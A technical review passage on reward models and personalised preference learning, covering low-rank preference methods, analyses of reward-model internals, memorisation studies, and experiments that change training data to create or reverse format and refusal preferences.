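In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) required each person's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. They kept the hidden states of an existing reward model fixed and learned V and the weights together. They used cross-validation to choose the number of basis rewards from values between 2 and 50, but did not report the values chosen. The table compares LoRe's published accuracy on new pairs with that of one pooled model for everyone.

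| Dataset | People | Pooled model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse version | 2,000 simulated users | 86.4% | 93.8% |
| Reddit summaries | 40 annotators | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| PRISM | 1,286 participants | 62.5% | 71.0% |

The simulated users in PersonalLLM are weighted combinations of ten reward models, so their preferences are low-rank by construction. The PRISM result would be the most impressive, because LoRe had an average of fewer than four training examples per participant.

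However, *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reports that a bug affected LoRe's published accuracies, citing private correspondence with the LoRe team. The released code formatted the preferred response as ordinary text but the rejected one as a Python list, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore use the brackets to tell the two responses apart in both the training and test pairs. When Eldagla and colleagues corrected the formatting, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model that supplied the hidden states.

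It is unclear how much of LoRe's published advantage the bug explains. The 98% does not match the 71.0% that Bose and colleagues reported for PRISM, and a pooled model trained on the same text could have exploited the brackets too. Until someone reruns the original comparisons on corrected data, they are poor evidence that a few basis rewards capture how people differ.

Shenfeld and colleagues used the same kind of weighted sum in PReF, their reward factorization method, but allowed negative weights and trained the network that produces the basis rewards. They used 8 basis rewards for the Attributes dataset and 6 for PRISM. Both sets of training preferences came from language models simulating users.

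In Attributes, each simulated user had two traits, such as liking formal and concise responses, drawn from the opposite ends of seven attributes, so it is unsurprising that about eight basis rewards were needed. PRISM's participants had judged different responses, so the researchers could not use their original choices and instead had GPT-4o choose for them based on their profiles. Using more than six basis rewards then brought little improvement, and the singular values of the preference matrix, which measure how much each additional dimension contributes, levelled off at about the same number. But a language model working from a profile may reduce a person to a few broad traits. The test also allowed only 40 answers per user, which favours models with few weights to estimate.

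The researchers did try the method on 28 real people, mostly graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering. They estimated each person's weights from 15 comparisons, then had participants choose between GPT-4o's ordinary answer and a personalised revision of it. Participants chose the revision 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This shows that people liked the revisions, but not that the revisions had to be tailored to each person, because the study didn't include revisions tailored to someone else or to the average participant. Those might have won just as often.

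### Separating shared and personal preferences

Eldagla and colleagues do make such a comparison. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), splits each person's weights into two parts:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u.

The population term w̄ is the same for everyone, and δ_u is person u's deviation from it. Setting every δ_u to zero leaves a single shared reward direction, Vw̄. If people have stable personal preferences that the model can represent, restoring the deviations should improve predictions on new pairs.

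They applied RBD to 200 Community Alignment annotators, with a median of 225 preference pairs per annotator. Personal differences seem likely to show up in this dataset, because Zhang and colleagues told annotators to follow their own opinions, not an external rubric. The hidden states came from an existing reward model. That model's own score served as the baseline and predicted 64.0% of the held-out choices.

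RBD raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points, to about 67%, and the shared direction accounted for the entire gain. The personal terms changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points (± standard deviation across repeated runs). Results were similar with 1 to 20 basis rewards.

Removing the penalty on large deviations, which might have suppressed real differences, did not help, and neither did restricting the analysis to annotators with at least 200 pairs. For 60 annotators the model had not seen, personal weights estimated from five pairs each lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points compared with the shared direction alone, because they mostly fitted noise. With 50 pairs each, accuracy was still 0.5 points lower. On PRISM, a direction fitted to a participant predicted that participant's choices about as well as a direction fitted to someone else did.

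A shared direction need not represent a simple preference. The researchers compared the shared direction, Vw̄, with the directions of eleven named concepts, such as confidence, helpfulness and formatting. Seven matched it better than random directions would, but none had a cosine above 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The concepts were also hard to tell apart in the hidden states. Safety and values, for example, had a cosine of 0.98. The researchers also flipped each label with a probability of one half and fitted the model again. The population weights were almost as large as before, but accuracy fell to 50%. So random labels also produce a reward direction, as the algebra of a scalar head implies.

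### Planting preferences to test the method

To test whether their method could detect personal differences, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users with known preferences over ten concepts and had them all judge the same responses. At least two users disagreed about which response was better on 37% of the distinct pairs. A single direction fitted to all users predicted 52% of held-out choices, while directions fitted to individual users predicted 91%. Averaged over several versions of the test, a user's own direction predicted their choices 40 percentage points more accurately than another user's direction did.

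They also planted a preference in PRISM's real hidden states. They divided the participants into two groups, one favouring a chosen direction and the other opposing it, and changed the differences between responses to match. The planted signal was half as large as a typical difference between two responses. With 15 pairs per person, accuracy was 0.54 without the signal and 0.83 with it.

These controls make the null result more convincing. They rule out a fault that would hide every personal difference, and the PRISM experiment shows that 15 pairs per person are enough to detect a strong one. They do not prove that individual differences are absent, because the planted preferences were unusually easy to detect. The artificial users chose without noise, and the researchers discarded pairs where a user had almost no preference. On PRISM, they report no results for signals weaker than half a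 typical difference.

The planted preferences were also simpler than they appear. Although they involved ten concepts, RBD predicted 89% of the artificial users' choices with one basis reward, which lets two people differ only in whether they like or dislike the same thing. Dividing the users into two opposed groups was therefore almost enough to predict their choices. Real people might instead have many small differences, or preferences that depend on the prompt in a way that no fixed direction can express. Even in this favourable setting, RBD matched only about half of the artificial users to their own planted direction.

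### Annotators who prefer prose to lists

Movva and colleagues improved predictions on Community Alignment by giving each annotator personal weights. The preference for prose over lists varied most between annotators, with a standard deviation of 0.42. The next most variable feature, at 0.22, was a similar preference about whether a response to a request for a draft came as prose or as an outline or template.

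People seem to disagree mainly about prose versus lists, but many smaller differences could matter more in total. If thirty unrelated features each had a standard deviation of 0.1, their variances would add up to 0.30, compared with a variance of 0.18 for prose versus lists.

To test personalisation, the researchers fitted shared weights on the less active half of the annotators. For each of the more active annotators, they then adjusted only the weight on prose, using between 1 and 16 of that person's conversations. AUC on the remaining conversations rose by up to 1.1%, a small but statistically significant gain. When only a few conversations were available, the gains were larger if the researchers chose ones whose responses differed strongly on the prose feature.

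This appears to conflict with RBD's null result, but the two studies tested different things:

- **Samples.** Both used English conversations and fairly active annotators. The typical Community Alignment annotator made 67 comparisons, according to Zhang and colleagues. Choosing the best of four responses can supply three preference pairs, so RBD's median of 225 pairs may represent only about 75 choices. The amount of data per person therefore probably does not explain the difference.
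- **Features.** Movva and colleagues adjusted one weight that they already knew varied between annotators. RBD had to discover the directions of disagreement in a space of 4,096 dimensions and estimate several weights per person. Noise in those estimates could cancel out a small benefit.
- **Metrics.** Accuracy changes only when the predicted winner changes. If a personal weight raises the predicted chance of the list winning from 60% to 75%, the predicted winner is still the list. AUC can improve in such cases, because it depends on how the predictions rank across pairs.

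By a rough calculation, personal weights might improve accuracy only slightly. Under the normal distribution that Movva and colleagues assume, the annotators who prefer prose have an average weight of about +0.23. When two responses differ by one standard unit of this feature and are otherwise equal, these annotators choose the prose about 56% of the time. A pooled model that predicts they will choose the list is right 44% of the time, so a personal weight improves accuracy on these choices by about 12 percentage points. But only 18% of annotators prefer prose, so if the feature decided the prediction in a tenth of pairs, overall accuracy would rise by about 0.2 points, about as much as RBD's accuracy varies between runs. The gain would be larger if the responses differed more.

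The results are compatible. Annotators disagree about lists, and knowing a person's taste helps a little. A direct test would add this one personal weight to RBD's shared direction and measure accuracy and AUC on the same pairs.

### Faces, artworks and jokes

Psychologists have richer data on how individuals judge things other than text. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, reanalysed ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters, who had judged faces, artworks, photographs or jokes. Each item has a position on eight shared axes, and a network infers four numbers describing a person from some of that person's judgements. Four models, each more flexible than the one before, use this information to predict the person's other judgements:

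- D0 assumes that everyone judges alike.
- D1 lets people weight the shared axes differently, but not reverse them.
- D2 also lets people reverse and mix the axes.
- D3 adds personal reactions to particular items that the axes cannot predict.

All the predictions were for people outside the training data. The table shows how much each extra freedom raised the correlation between predicted and actual judgements.

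| Judgements | D1 over D0 | D2 over D1 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of faces (1,682 people) | +0.039 | +0.002 |
| Photographs, AADB dataset (68 people) | +0.029 | +0.003 |
| Photographs, EVA dataset (175 people) | +0.017 | +0.020 |
| Artworks, LAPIS dataset (553 people) | +0.123 | +0.021 |
| Some of the same artworks, other raters (129 people) | +0.028 | +0.007 |

For faces, different weights on the same axes were enough to describe how raters' preferences differed, and a separate check of each rater's weights found no statistically detectable reversals. For artworks, allowing reversals helped. One axis, which closely followed preferences for abstract or figurative art, accounted for 64% of the variation in raters' weights, and 28% of raters were on the opposite side of that axis from the population average.

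These raters belonged to a distribution with a single peak, not to a separate group. The average was only 0.62 standard deviations from zero, so ordinary variation put some raters on the other side. Movva and colleagues' estimate for prose and lists is similar, with an average 0.88 standard deviations from zero, but they assumed a normal distribution, whereas Higashi examined the shape.

Many more people reverse the consensus on one axis than oppose it as a whole. Only 9.6% of LAPIS raters had weights that, taken together, pointed against the population's. In RBD's fits with one basis reward, 1.3% of Community Alignment annotators had a reversed direction. A model can therefore predict most people fairly well from shared preferences and still be wrong about a large minority on a particular property.

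The amount of disagreement also depended on who was judging. When 129 students in Japan and China rated some of the LAPIS artworks, only 3.1% had weights that opposed the population overall. The smaller sample did not explain this low figure, because random groups of 129 LAPIS raters still showed large differences. Across four datasets, personal weights largely failed to predict attributes such as age and sex. Prolific's HUMAINE study similarly found that demographics explain about 1% of how people judge AI models.

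These findings support the idea that shared axes can describe individual differences, but they do not show how many axes are needed, because Higashi chose the sizes of the representations. The test of item-specific reactions covered only faces, and D3 brought no improvement on new faces. The study was also exploratory, and Higashi wrote the four hypotheses after analyzing the first dataset. People may also apply more varied standards when choosing between two answers to a question than when rating a face.

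### What pooling does to opposite preferences

A standard reward model pools everyone's choices. In the linear model with small margins and no penalty, the pooled weight on each property is approximately the average of people's personal weights if everyone judges similar pairs.

Suppose two people weight accuracy, humour and formality as follows:

| | Accuracy | Humour | Formality |
|---|---|---|---|
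| First person | 1 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Second person | 1 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| Pooled model | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each person cares about three properties, but the pooled reward depends on only one because their opposite preferences about humour and formality cancel. A reward model trained on the pooled data would therefore learn a simpler preference than either person has. More labels from the same two people would not change this.

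Pooling can also produce a reward with more components than any one person's. If ten people all value accuracy, and each also values one property that nobody else cares about, every personal reward has two components and the pooled reward has eleven. Opposing preferences cancel only when they are roughly balanced, and the disagreement over prose and lists in Community Alignment is too lopsided to cancel.

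Opposite preferences cancel most clearly in data where they were planted. With two opposed groups planted in PRISM, one pooled direction predicted 57% of choices, while personal directions predicted 88%. RBD found no comparable gap in the original PRISM or Community Alignment choices. If large, stable and opposite preferences had cancelled in those datasets, the personal terms should have recovered some of them, provided RBD's hidden states represent them. Pooling could still hide many weaker differences. Finding them would probably require more choices per person and many people judging the same responses.

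## What analyses of trained models find inside them

If a few hidden-state directions represent a learned preference, analyses of trained networks should find them. Luo and colleagues searched for such directions by applying PCA to the differences between the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses. They used each principal component as a separate reward head and called the result Decomposed Reward Models. PCA doesn't determine the sign of a direction, so they used 50 components and their negatives, for a total of 100 heads.

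The hidden states came from two existing reward models, based on Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B. For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary scalar head on the same hidden states and pairs. The table gives accuracies for the Gemma model. The first four rows come from RewardBench and the last two from RPR, a benchmark of preferences about specific qualities. Components are numbered from 0, so component 0 has the most variance.

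| Test | Trained head | Best component | Its number |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench overall | 0.733 | 0.735 | 0 |
| Difficult chat | 0.467 | 0.660 | 3 |
| Safety | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0 and 8 |
| Reasoning | 0.759 | 0.821 | 32 |
| User-friendliness | 0.506 | 0.798 | 9 and 26 |
| Humour | 0.690 | 0.964 | 9 |

With the Llama model, component 0 again slightly outperformed the trained head on RewardBench overall (0.869 against 0.862). One direction therefore does about as well as a trained head on average, and others do much better on particular qualities. Luo and colleagues offer a derivation connecting PCA to preference learning, but it does not explain these results.

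### Why the top component should fit worst

The derivation centres the differences, so that E[z] = 0, and looks for the best reward direction w of length 1. In the small-margin expansion of log σ, centring makes the linear term average to zero, which leaves

E[log σ(w · z)] ≈ −log 2 − (wᵀΣw)/8.

Here wᵀΣw is the variance of the differences along w. The first principal component is the unit direction with the largest variance. Because the variance term has a minus sign, this direction gives the lowest value of the objective, so it is the worst unit direction. If the variance is 1 along one component and 0.25 along another, the objective is about −0.818 for the first and −0.724 for the second. Both are worse than the −0.693 for a model that scores every response the same.

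Luo and colleagues missed this because they did not specify the sign of the constant c. They write the condition for a maximum as cΣw = 2λw, which looks like the equation for a principal component. But c is −1/4, λ is positive and variances cannot be negative, so the only solution is w = 0. (If w must have length 1, every principal component satisfies the corresponding condition, but the top one gives the minimum.) The result holds even without the small-margin approximation, because log σ is concave and so no w can achieve a better average than w = 0 when the average difference is zero. In the small-margin solution, information about what people prefer enters only through the average difference μ, which centring removes.

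PCA also makes little use of the labels. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses turns z into −z, which leaves the product zzᵀ unchanged, so PCA without centring would return the same components if someone shuffled the labels. With centring, the covariance matrix is E[zzᵀ] − μμᵀ, so the labels can only reduce the variance along the direction in which chosen responses tend to differ from rejected ones. For example, if a direction ranks 70% of pairs correctly and the differences along it follow a normal distribution, their mean is about 0.52 standard deviations, and centring removes about 22% of their average squared size. Such a direction may still be the first component, but only because responses differ widely along it, regardless of which one people chose.

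### Where the components' success comes from

The researchers ran PCA with the default settings of the software library scikit-learn, which subtract the mean, so the mean difference cannot be the reason component 0 came first. A more likely explanation is that both networks were already reward models. Their earlier training had pushed the hidden states of good and bad responses apart along the original reward direction, and PCA finds directions along which hidden states lie far apart. Component 0 may therefore be the original reward direction, which could be tested by measuring the angle between the two.

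The other accuracies in the table are too high, because Luo and colleagues used the test examples to pick the best of 100 heads for each quality. RPR has only slightly more than 80 examples of humour, so the best of 100 heads guessing at random would still score about 0.64. Luck alone therefore cannot explain component 9's score of 0.964, but the component would probably do worse on new examples.

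A second experiment avoids this problem. For each quality in RPR, the researchers used five labelled pairs to weight the 100 heads, then tested the weighted combination on other pairs. Each head's weight was proportional to exp(−L), where L is its loss on the five pairs.

PCA supplies the axes, and the mean difference over the five labelled pairs determines which direction along each axis raises the combined score. Because log σ(t) − log σ(−t) = t, the weight on a component w_i is exp(w_i · m) times the weight on its negative, where m is the average of z over the five pairs, after scaling. The combined score therefore rises along w_i if the preferred responses lie further along w_i on average, and falls otherwise.

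To see how much the choice of axes matters, the researchers also tried 100 random directions with the same five pairs:

| Source of hidden states | Trained head | Random directions | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B reward model | 0.714 | 0.848 | 0.900 |
| Llama 3 8B reward model | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.931 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 0.746 | 0.630 | 0.796 |

(The first two rows give the better of two kinds of random direction.) The trained head did not receive the five pairs, so it did worse partly because it lacked information about which quality the test would reward. With the Gemma reward model, random directions achieved 72% of the improvement that principal components did. On humour alone, random directions reached 0.907, so information about humour is probably spread over many directions, and component 9 is not a dedicated humour axis.

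The components helped more in the instruction-tuned model, where random directions did worse than the trained head. (The paper credits the method with gains of 7.8% on RewardBench and 26% on RPR over the trained head in this model. Those are its gains over random directions, and the correct figures are about 9% and 7%.)

### Information that a score ignores

The humour results show that a hidden state can contain information that the reward head barely uses. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured such information with a benchmark called MRMBench. They froze a reward model and trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict labels from the hidden state at the end of the response. One probe, trained on labels from PKU-SafeRLHF, predicted whether a response was harmful, and five others predicted HelpSteer's attributes.

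In the easier version of the benchmark, with two labels per task, probes averaged 75.2% accuracy on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 79.6% on a reward model from the same family. Accuracy on harmlessness was 80.4% for the instruction-tuned model and 90.9% for the reward model, but the reward model's advantage on the other five attributes was only 2 to 5 points. Most of what the probes could detect was therefore present without reward training, which is consistent with preference training reusing an existing representation. The comparison is imperfect because developers often train instruction-tuned models on preferences too.

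Some of the accuracies may be weak evidence about hidden states. Probes on five reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, and probes on three scored exactly 82.2% on verbosity. The simplest explanation is that these probes always predicted the more common label.

*AntiPaSTO* (2026) points out that probe accuracy is a correlation and does not establish that a model uses what the probe finds. Suppose a final hidden state has two entries. The first measures clarity, and the second is 1 for harmful responses and 0 for others. A probe that reads the second entry is always right, whatever the reward direction w is. But harmfulness has no effect on the score if w = (1, 0), and lowers the score by three points if w = (1, −3).

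At the final layer, researchers can calculate whether the score changes with a property such as harmfulness. They subtract the average hidden state of harmless responses from that of harmful ones, and the inner product of the result with w is the average difference in score. In earlier layers, the effect depends on everything the network computes afterwards, so researchers have to change the hidden state and measure how the score changes.

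Huo and colleagues instead use distances to try to infer which attributes a score relies on. They group the hidden states of labelled responses into clusters, one set for each attribute, and measure how close a new response lies to each cluster's centre. They interpret a short distance as a sign that the score relies on that attribute. But with w = (1, 0), a response can lie at the centre of the harmful cluster even though harmfulness does not affect its score. The distances may be useful for other purposes, since a method that used them improved a language model's win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark by 5.2 points.

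### Building the score from sparse features

Another approach is to compute the score from features that people can describe, so that every feature with a nonzero weight contributes to it. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, did this with a reward model called SARM. They first trained a sparse autoencoder on hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model as it processed web text. They then discarded the layers above and attached a scalar head to the autoencoder's features. Finally, they trained the head and the lower layers on a dataset of 80,000 preference pairs, keeping the autoencoder fixed. The score is

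r(x, y) = Σ w_i z_i,

where z_i is the strength of feature i and w_i is its weight.

GPT-4o described the features from passages that activated them. One feature, with a positive weight of about 0.0008, responds to calculations and programming, and another responds to ethical considerations such as privacy. When the researchers changed the weights of some safety-related features, scores changed substantially on the targeted data but barely on the original data. This is causal evidence that those features affect the score, which a probe cannot provide.

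A feature influences which response the reward model prefers only if it has a nonzero weight and its strength differs between the responses. A positive weight on programming therefore does not mean that the model prefers code. Two answers to a programming question will usually activate this feature about equally, so it adds about the same amount to both scores.

SARM also does not show that learned preferences are simple, because the researchers set in advance both the number of features in the autoencoder and the maximum number that can be active for any response. The autoencoder has 16 times as many features as the hidden state has entries, so a hidden state of 4,096 numbers gives 65,536 features, of which at most 192 can be active. A more informative test would set the smallest weights to zero and check how many features the model needs to keep its accuracy.

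### What a dataset adds to a reward model

Comparing a reward model before and after it learns from a dataset can show which properties that dataset taught it to reward. In *SEAL* (2025), Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues compared two open-source reward models of 435 million parameters each. (The work is unrelated to Scale AI's SEAL Showdown.) The first had learned from three datasets, and the second from the same three plus HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the responses in HH-RLHF for 19 features, such as harmlessness, eloquence and refusal. The researchers then fitted the regression

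r(t) = α_i + Σ β_k t_k + ε.

Here t_k is 1 if text t has feature k and 0 otherwise, and α_i is a separate constant for each prompt. The coefficient β_k, called the feature imprint, is therefore the average difference in score between responses to the same prompt that do and don't have the feature, with the other features held constant.

The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the first model to 2.09 in the second, while the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry model, a harmless response's chance of beating an otherwise similar harmful one rose from 30% to 89%, and an eloquent response's chance of beating an otherwise similar but less eloquent one fell from 80% to 69%.

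This is fairly good evidence that the data determine which properties a reward model weighs most, because only the second model's training included HH-RLHF. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models and measures the second on its own training data. The coefficients also don't show how much of the score the 19 features explain together, so we can't tell from them whether the preference is low-dimensional.

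Even after training on HH-RLHF, the second model disagreed with 26% of the dataset's human labels. Both models disagreed with the label in 18% of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo matched the human choice in only 34% of those pairs, compared with 86% of the pairs where both models agreed with the label. Revel and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to noisy labels. They also suggest that the language models share an interpretation of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from the crowdworkers'. If that interpretation came from pretraining, training on the labels did not fully replace it.

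### General rules and memorised exceptions

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, came closer to measuring how much a list of features explains. They trained a reward model 25 times on different subsets of PRISM and did the same with Community Alignment, including each preference pair in 20 of the 25 runs. They measured memorisation of a pair as the average probability the models gave the human's choice when they had trained on the pair, minus the average when they had not. For example, averages of 0.9 and 0.3 would give a difference of 0.6.

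The researchers annotated each response for 84 features, including its length, emotional tone, politeness and compliance with the request. They added metadata, such as who made the choice and which language model wrote the response. A small neural network then used the differences in these features between the chosen and rejected responses to predict the reward models' performance on each pair. On held-out pairs, it explained 52% of the variance in performance in PRISM and 38% in Community Alignment.

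These figures give moderate support to the idea that learned preferences are simple. Since the differences always compare the chosen response with the rejected one, a network that predicts how well a reward model does is largely predicting which response the reward model scores higher. Each estimate of held-out performance comes from only five runs, so some of the unexplained variance is noise. But 84 features plus metadata is a long list, and a neural network can combine them in complicated ways. Some of the metadata, such as how strongly people preferred the chosen response, isn't a property of the text.

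In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which of 21 language models had written each response. The reward models never saw this information directly, but they could recognise a language model's style. They favoured some language models over others, broadly in line with people's preferences, and did especially badly on unseen pairs in which the preferred response came from a usually disfavoured model. In Community Alignment, the same language model wrote all the responses to a prompt, so the reward models couldn't use this shortcut. They did poorly there on unseen choices by annotators with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment.

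The reward models also used length and compliance as shortcuts. They tended to favour longer and more complex responses in pairs they had not trained on, and they memorised pairs in which the simpler response had won. In the PRISM pairs they memorised most heavily, the chosen responses were brief, sometimes a single word. So asking for replies of 50 words or fewer did not stop the reward models from relying on length.

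A reward model can therefore fit varied choices by memorising many of the exceptions, and still apply a few simple rules to new responses. Analysing only its training pairs could make its general preference look more complex than it is.

The reward models also memorised pairs in which people strongly preferred one response, although Verhoeven and colleagues think an ideal model would memorise only pairs in which the preference was slight. The training objective for PRISM used the strength of people's preferences, which may have contributed. That cannot explain the same pattern in Community Alignment, where the researchers estimated preference strength from other annotators' ratings and did not give it to the reward models. They caution that all their results are associations, not causal effects on the reward models' inner workings.

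### Does DPO add one fixed vector?

DPO trains no separate reward model, so no scalar head imposes a single reward direction. *D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless describes DPO's effect as adding a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to the hidden state. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) sets out the derivation and its limits.

A language model gives each possible next token y a probability proportional to exp(h · e_y), where h is its final hidden state and e_y is the token's output vector. Comparing two tokens after the same prompt cancels the normalising constant:

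log P(y⁺) − log P(y⁻) = h · (e_{y⁺} − e_{y⁻}) = h · v.

The gradient pushes the hidden state h along v, which makes y⁺ more likely. If every training pair compares the same two tokens, such as "Yes" and "No", it always pushes in the same direction. If small parameter changes also shift all hidden states in roughly the same way, DPO roughly adds one fixed vector to h. For example, if v has length 2, adding 0.5v raises the log-odds of "Yes" over "No" by 2 on every prompt.

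This direction, v, comes from the model's output vectors, and the labels determine only whether training pushes along it or against it. Finding a single direction in this setting, as in a scalar head, is therefore not evidence about how complex people's preferences are.

The approximation fails when the compared tokens vary, because each pair of tokens has its own v. It can also fail when the tokens stay the same but the preferred one depends on the request. For example, people may prefer "Sure" to "Sorry" at the start of answers to harmless requests, but "Sorry" to "Sure" for dangerous ones. Adding any multiple of v then improves one kind of answer and worsens the other by the same amount. DPO can learn to shift h in opposite directions for the two kinds of request, which adding a fixed vector cannot do.

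For two full responses, the formula is exact only at the first token where they differ. After that, the model is continuing two different texts, so the hidden states differ and the normalising constants no longer cancel. For responses of several hundred tokens, the total preference gap is the sum of many terms with different directions.

The evidence from experiments on trained models is mixed. In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) switched off components of a language model, such as attention heads, one at a time and measured how much this changed the model's preference for a target behaviour. Some components increased this preference and others reduced it. DPO substantially reorganised these effects and could weaken the opposing ones, often without eliminating them.

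That looks unlike a single fixed shift, but it doesn't rule one out, because a vector added in an early layer changes the input to every later layer and could alter the effects of many components at once. To test for a fixed shift, researchers would need to compare each layer's hidden states before and after DPO and check whether they differ by the same vector on different prompts.

In the same study, trained controllers with only 256 to 16,384 parameters achieved results competitive with released DPO models on three tasks: answering from supplied evidence that contradicted the model's memory, writing film reviews with a desired sentiment, and summarising Reddit posts. The controllers adjusted the language model's hidden states at a few points and left its own parameters unchanged. Some added a constant vector, while others computed a low-rank adjustment from the current hidden state. The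 comparison did not match the methods' training data or computing budgets.

Other work constructs steering vectors from preference pairs more directly. One method averages the difference in hidden states between preferred and dispreferred responses, which is μ again. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that such averages often represent the target behaviour inaccurately, and proposes training the vector on the pairs instead. *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (2025) describes a method that selects a vector without training. Zhang and colleagues report that it matches or beats DPO on mathematical reasoning and code generation.

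These results show that a small change to the hidden states can be enough to produce a preferred behaviour, but not that DPO makes such a small change or that one would be enough for a general preference dataset. Each experiment also tested a fairly narrow behaviour. A vector that makes film reviews more positive needs to do much less than a preference model that must recognise a correct proof, decline a dangerous request and comfort someone who is grieving.

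## Experiments that change the training data, the feedback or the base model

The data, the feedback and the base model all shape a model's learned preference, so analysing the finished model can't show why that preference looks simple. Experiments that change one of the three and keep the others fixed give much better evidence about causes. If simple data produce simple preferences, changing the data should change how many properties a reward model responds to, while changing the base model should have little effect. Singhal and colleagues ran one such experiment, balancing the lengths of winning and losing responses.

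### A few hundred pairs can create a format preference

*From Lists to Emojis* tested how few pairs it takes to make a reward model prefer bold text or lists. The researchers took preference pairs from UltraFeedback and deleted those containing the format. They then added pairs of responses that differed only in the format, always labelling the formatted response as preferred, and trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B. The table shows how often the model scored the formatted version higher in 200 test pairs that also differed only in format, counting ties as half.

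| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

UltraFeedback supplied at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is no more than about 500.

The linear model of reward training explains why so few pairs are enough. Suppose a fraction ε of the pairs differ only in bold text, by one unit, and the bold response always wins. No other pair differs in bold text at all. The entries for bold text in μ and Σ are then both ε, so its weight is

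w = 2ε / (ε + 8λ).

Without a penalty, the weight is 2 however small ε is, because no other pair provides evidence against it. With λ = 0.001, the weight is 0.30 when ε is 0.14% and 0.93 when ε is 0.7%. Training for one pass through the data probably limits the weight in a similar way, which would explain why adding more pairs had a larger effect.

So simple data may not produce a simple preference. Even if two properties determined 99% of the choices, a reward model could learn several other preferences from the remaining 1%, as long as nothing else in the data contradicted them.

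The win rates show that a preference exists but not how strong it is. When two responses differ only in bold text, any positive weight on bold text makes the bold version win. Training language models with the reward models gives better evidence of strength. DPO with any of the reward models, including the one without added pairs, made a language model use more bold text and lists. Adding bold pairs to the reward model's data increased bold text further. Iterative DPO and PPO, which keep generating and scoring new answers during training, increased the use of these formats more than a single round of DPO did.

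The reward model without added pairs still preferred bold text 57.5% of the time. With 200 test pairs, this is about two standard errors above 50%, so it may be partly luck. If the preference is real, it could come from the base model, which often writes in bold. But the base model also often writes lists, and the reward model had almost no preference for those, so a base model's writing habits do not always become a reward model's preferences.

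The same preference pairs can also produce reward models that treat format very differently, depending on the training objective. When the researchers left the formatted responses in UltraFeedback, an ordinary reward model preferred bold text in 89.0% of test pairs and lists in 92.5%. They then trained a model with two heads, one for quality and one for format, and penalised the quality head when its scores correlated with the amount of formatting. The win rates fell to 50.5% and 53.0%. (One sentence in the paper attributes these rates to the format head, which looks like a slip.) Average accuracy across the four parts of a filtered RewardBench was 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the ordinary model. Deleting the formatted pairs instead removed 57% of the data and lowered accuracy to 78.4%.

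### Reversing the labels on refusals

Movva and colleagues changed only the labels. They took the Chatbot Arena pairs that most strongly contrasted a refusal with an unsafe answer and swapped the preferred and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of them. They then trained a reward model based on Llama 3.2 3B and tested it on *RewardBench 2* (2025).

Accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Accuracy on other questions, including mathematics and instruction-following, stayed within the original model's 95% confidence interval.

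Because the prompts, responses and base model were the same, this is strong evidence that the labels caused the change. Label noise could have pulled the safety score from 8.9% towards 25% but not past it, so the reward model must have learned something from the reversed labels. It lost little performance elsewhere, which suggests that its preference about refusals was largely separable from its other preferences, rather than part of a single, indivisible sense of which response is better. However, the experiment reversed one preference without changing how many preferences the data contained.

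### Rewriting responses to isolate one property

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models with people on pairs of answers that isolate five properties: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each property, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to have more of it, then rewrote the results to remove it. Comparing the two rewritten versions helps cancel out side effects of rewriting.

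Three people judged each pair, and the researchers used the majority verdict. They tested four reward models with different base models, all trained on the Skywork preference dataset. These models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of pairs on average. Disagreement exceeded 50% for vagueness and jargon but was about 13% for list structure. The models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people preferred it about as often.

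Across the five properties, the correlation between having more of a property and being preferred averaged +0.36 for the models and −0.12 for people. The paper describes the properties as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's. The signs also differ, so on average the models rewarded properties that people mildly disliked.

### Looking for the cause in the training pairs

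To see whether the training data could explain this, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 Skywork pairs. When only one response had a list structure, it won 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time.

The rise from 65.5% in the training data to 89.5% in the tests could occur even if training did not exaggerate the preference for structure. The rewritten pairs differ in little besides structure, so even a modest weight on structure can determine most of the choices, whereas differences in accuracy, relevance and other qualities also affect the choices in ordinary pairs.

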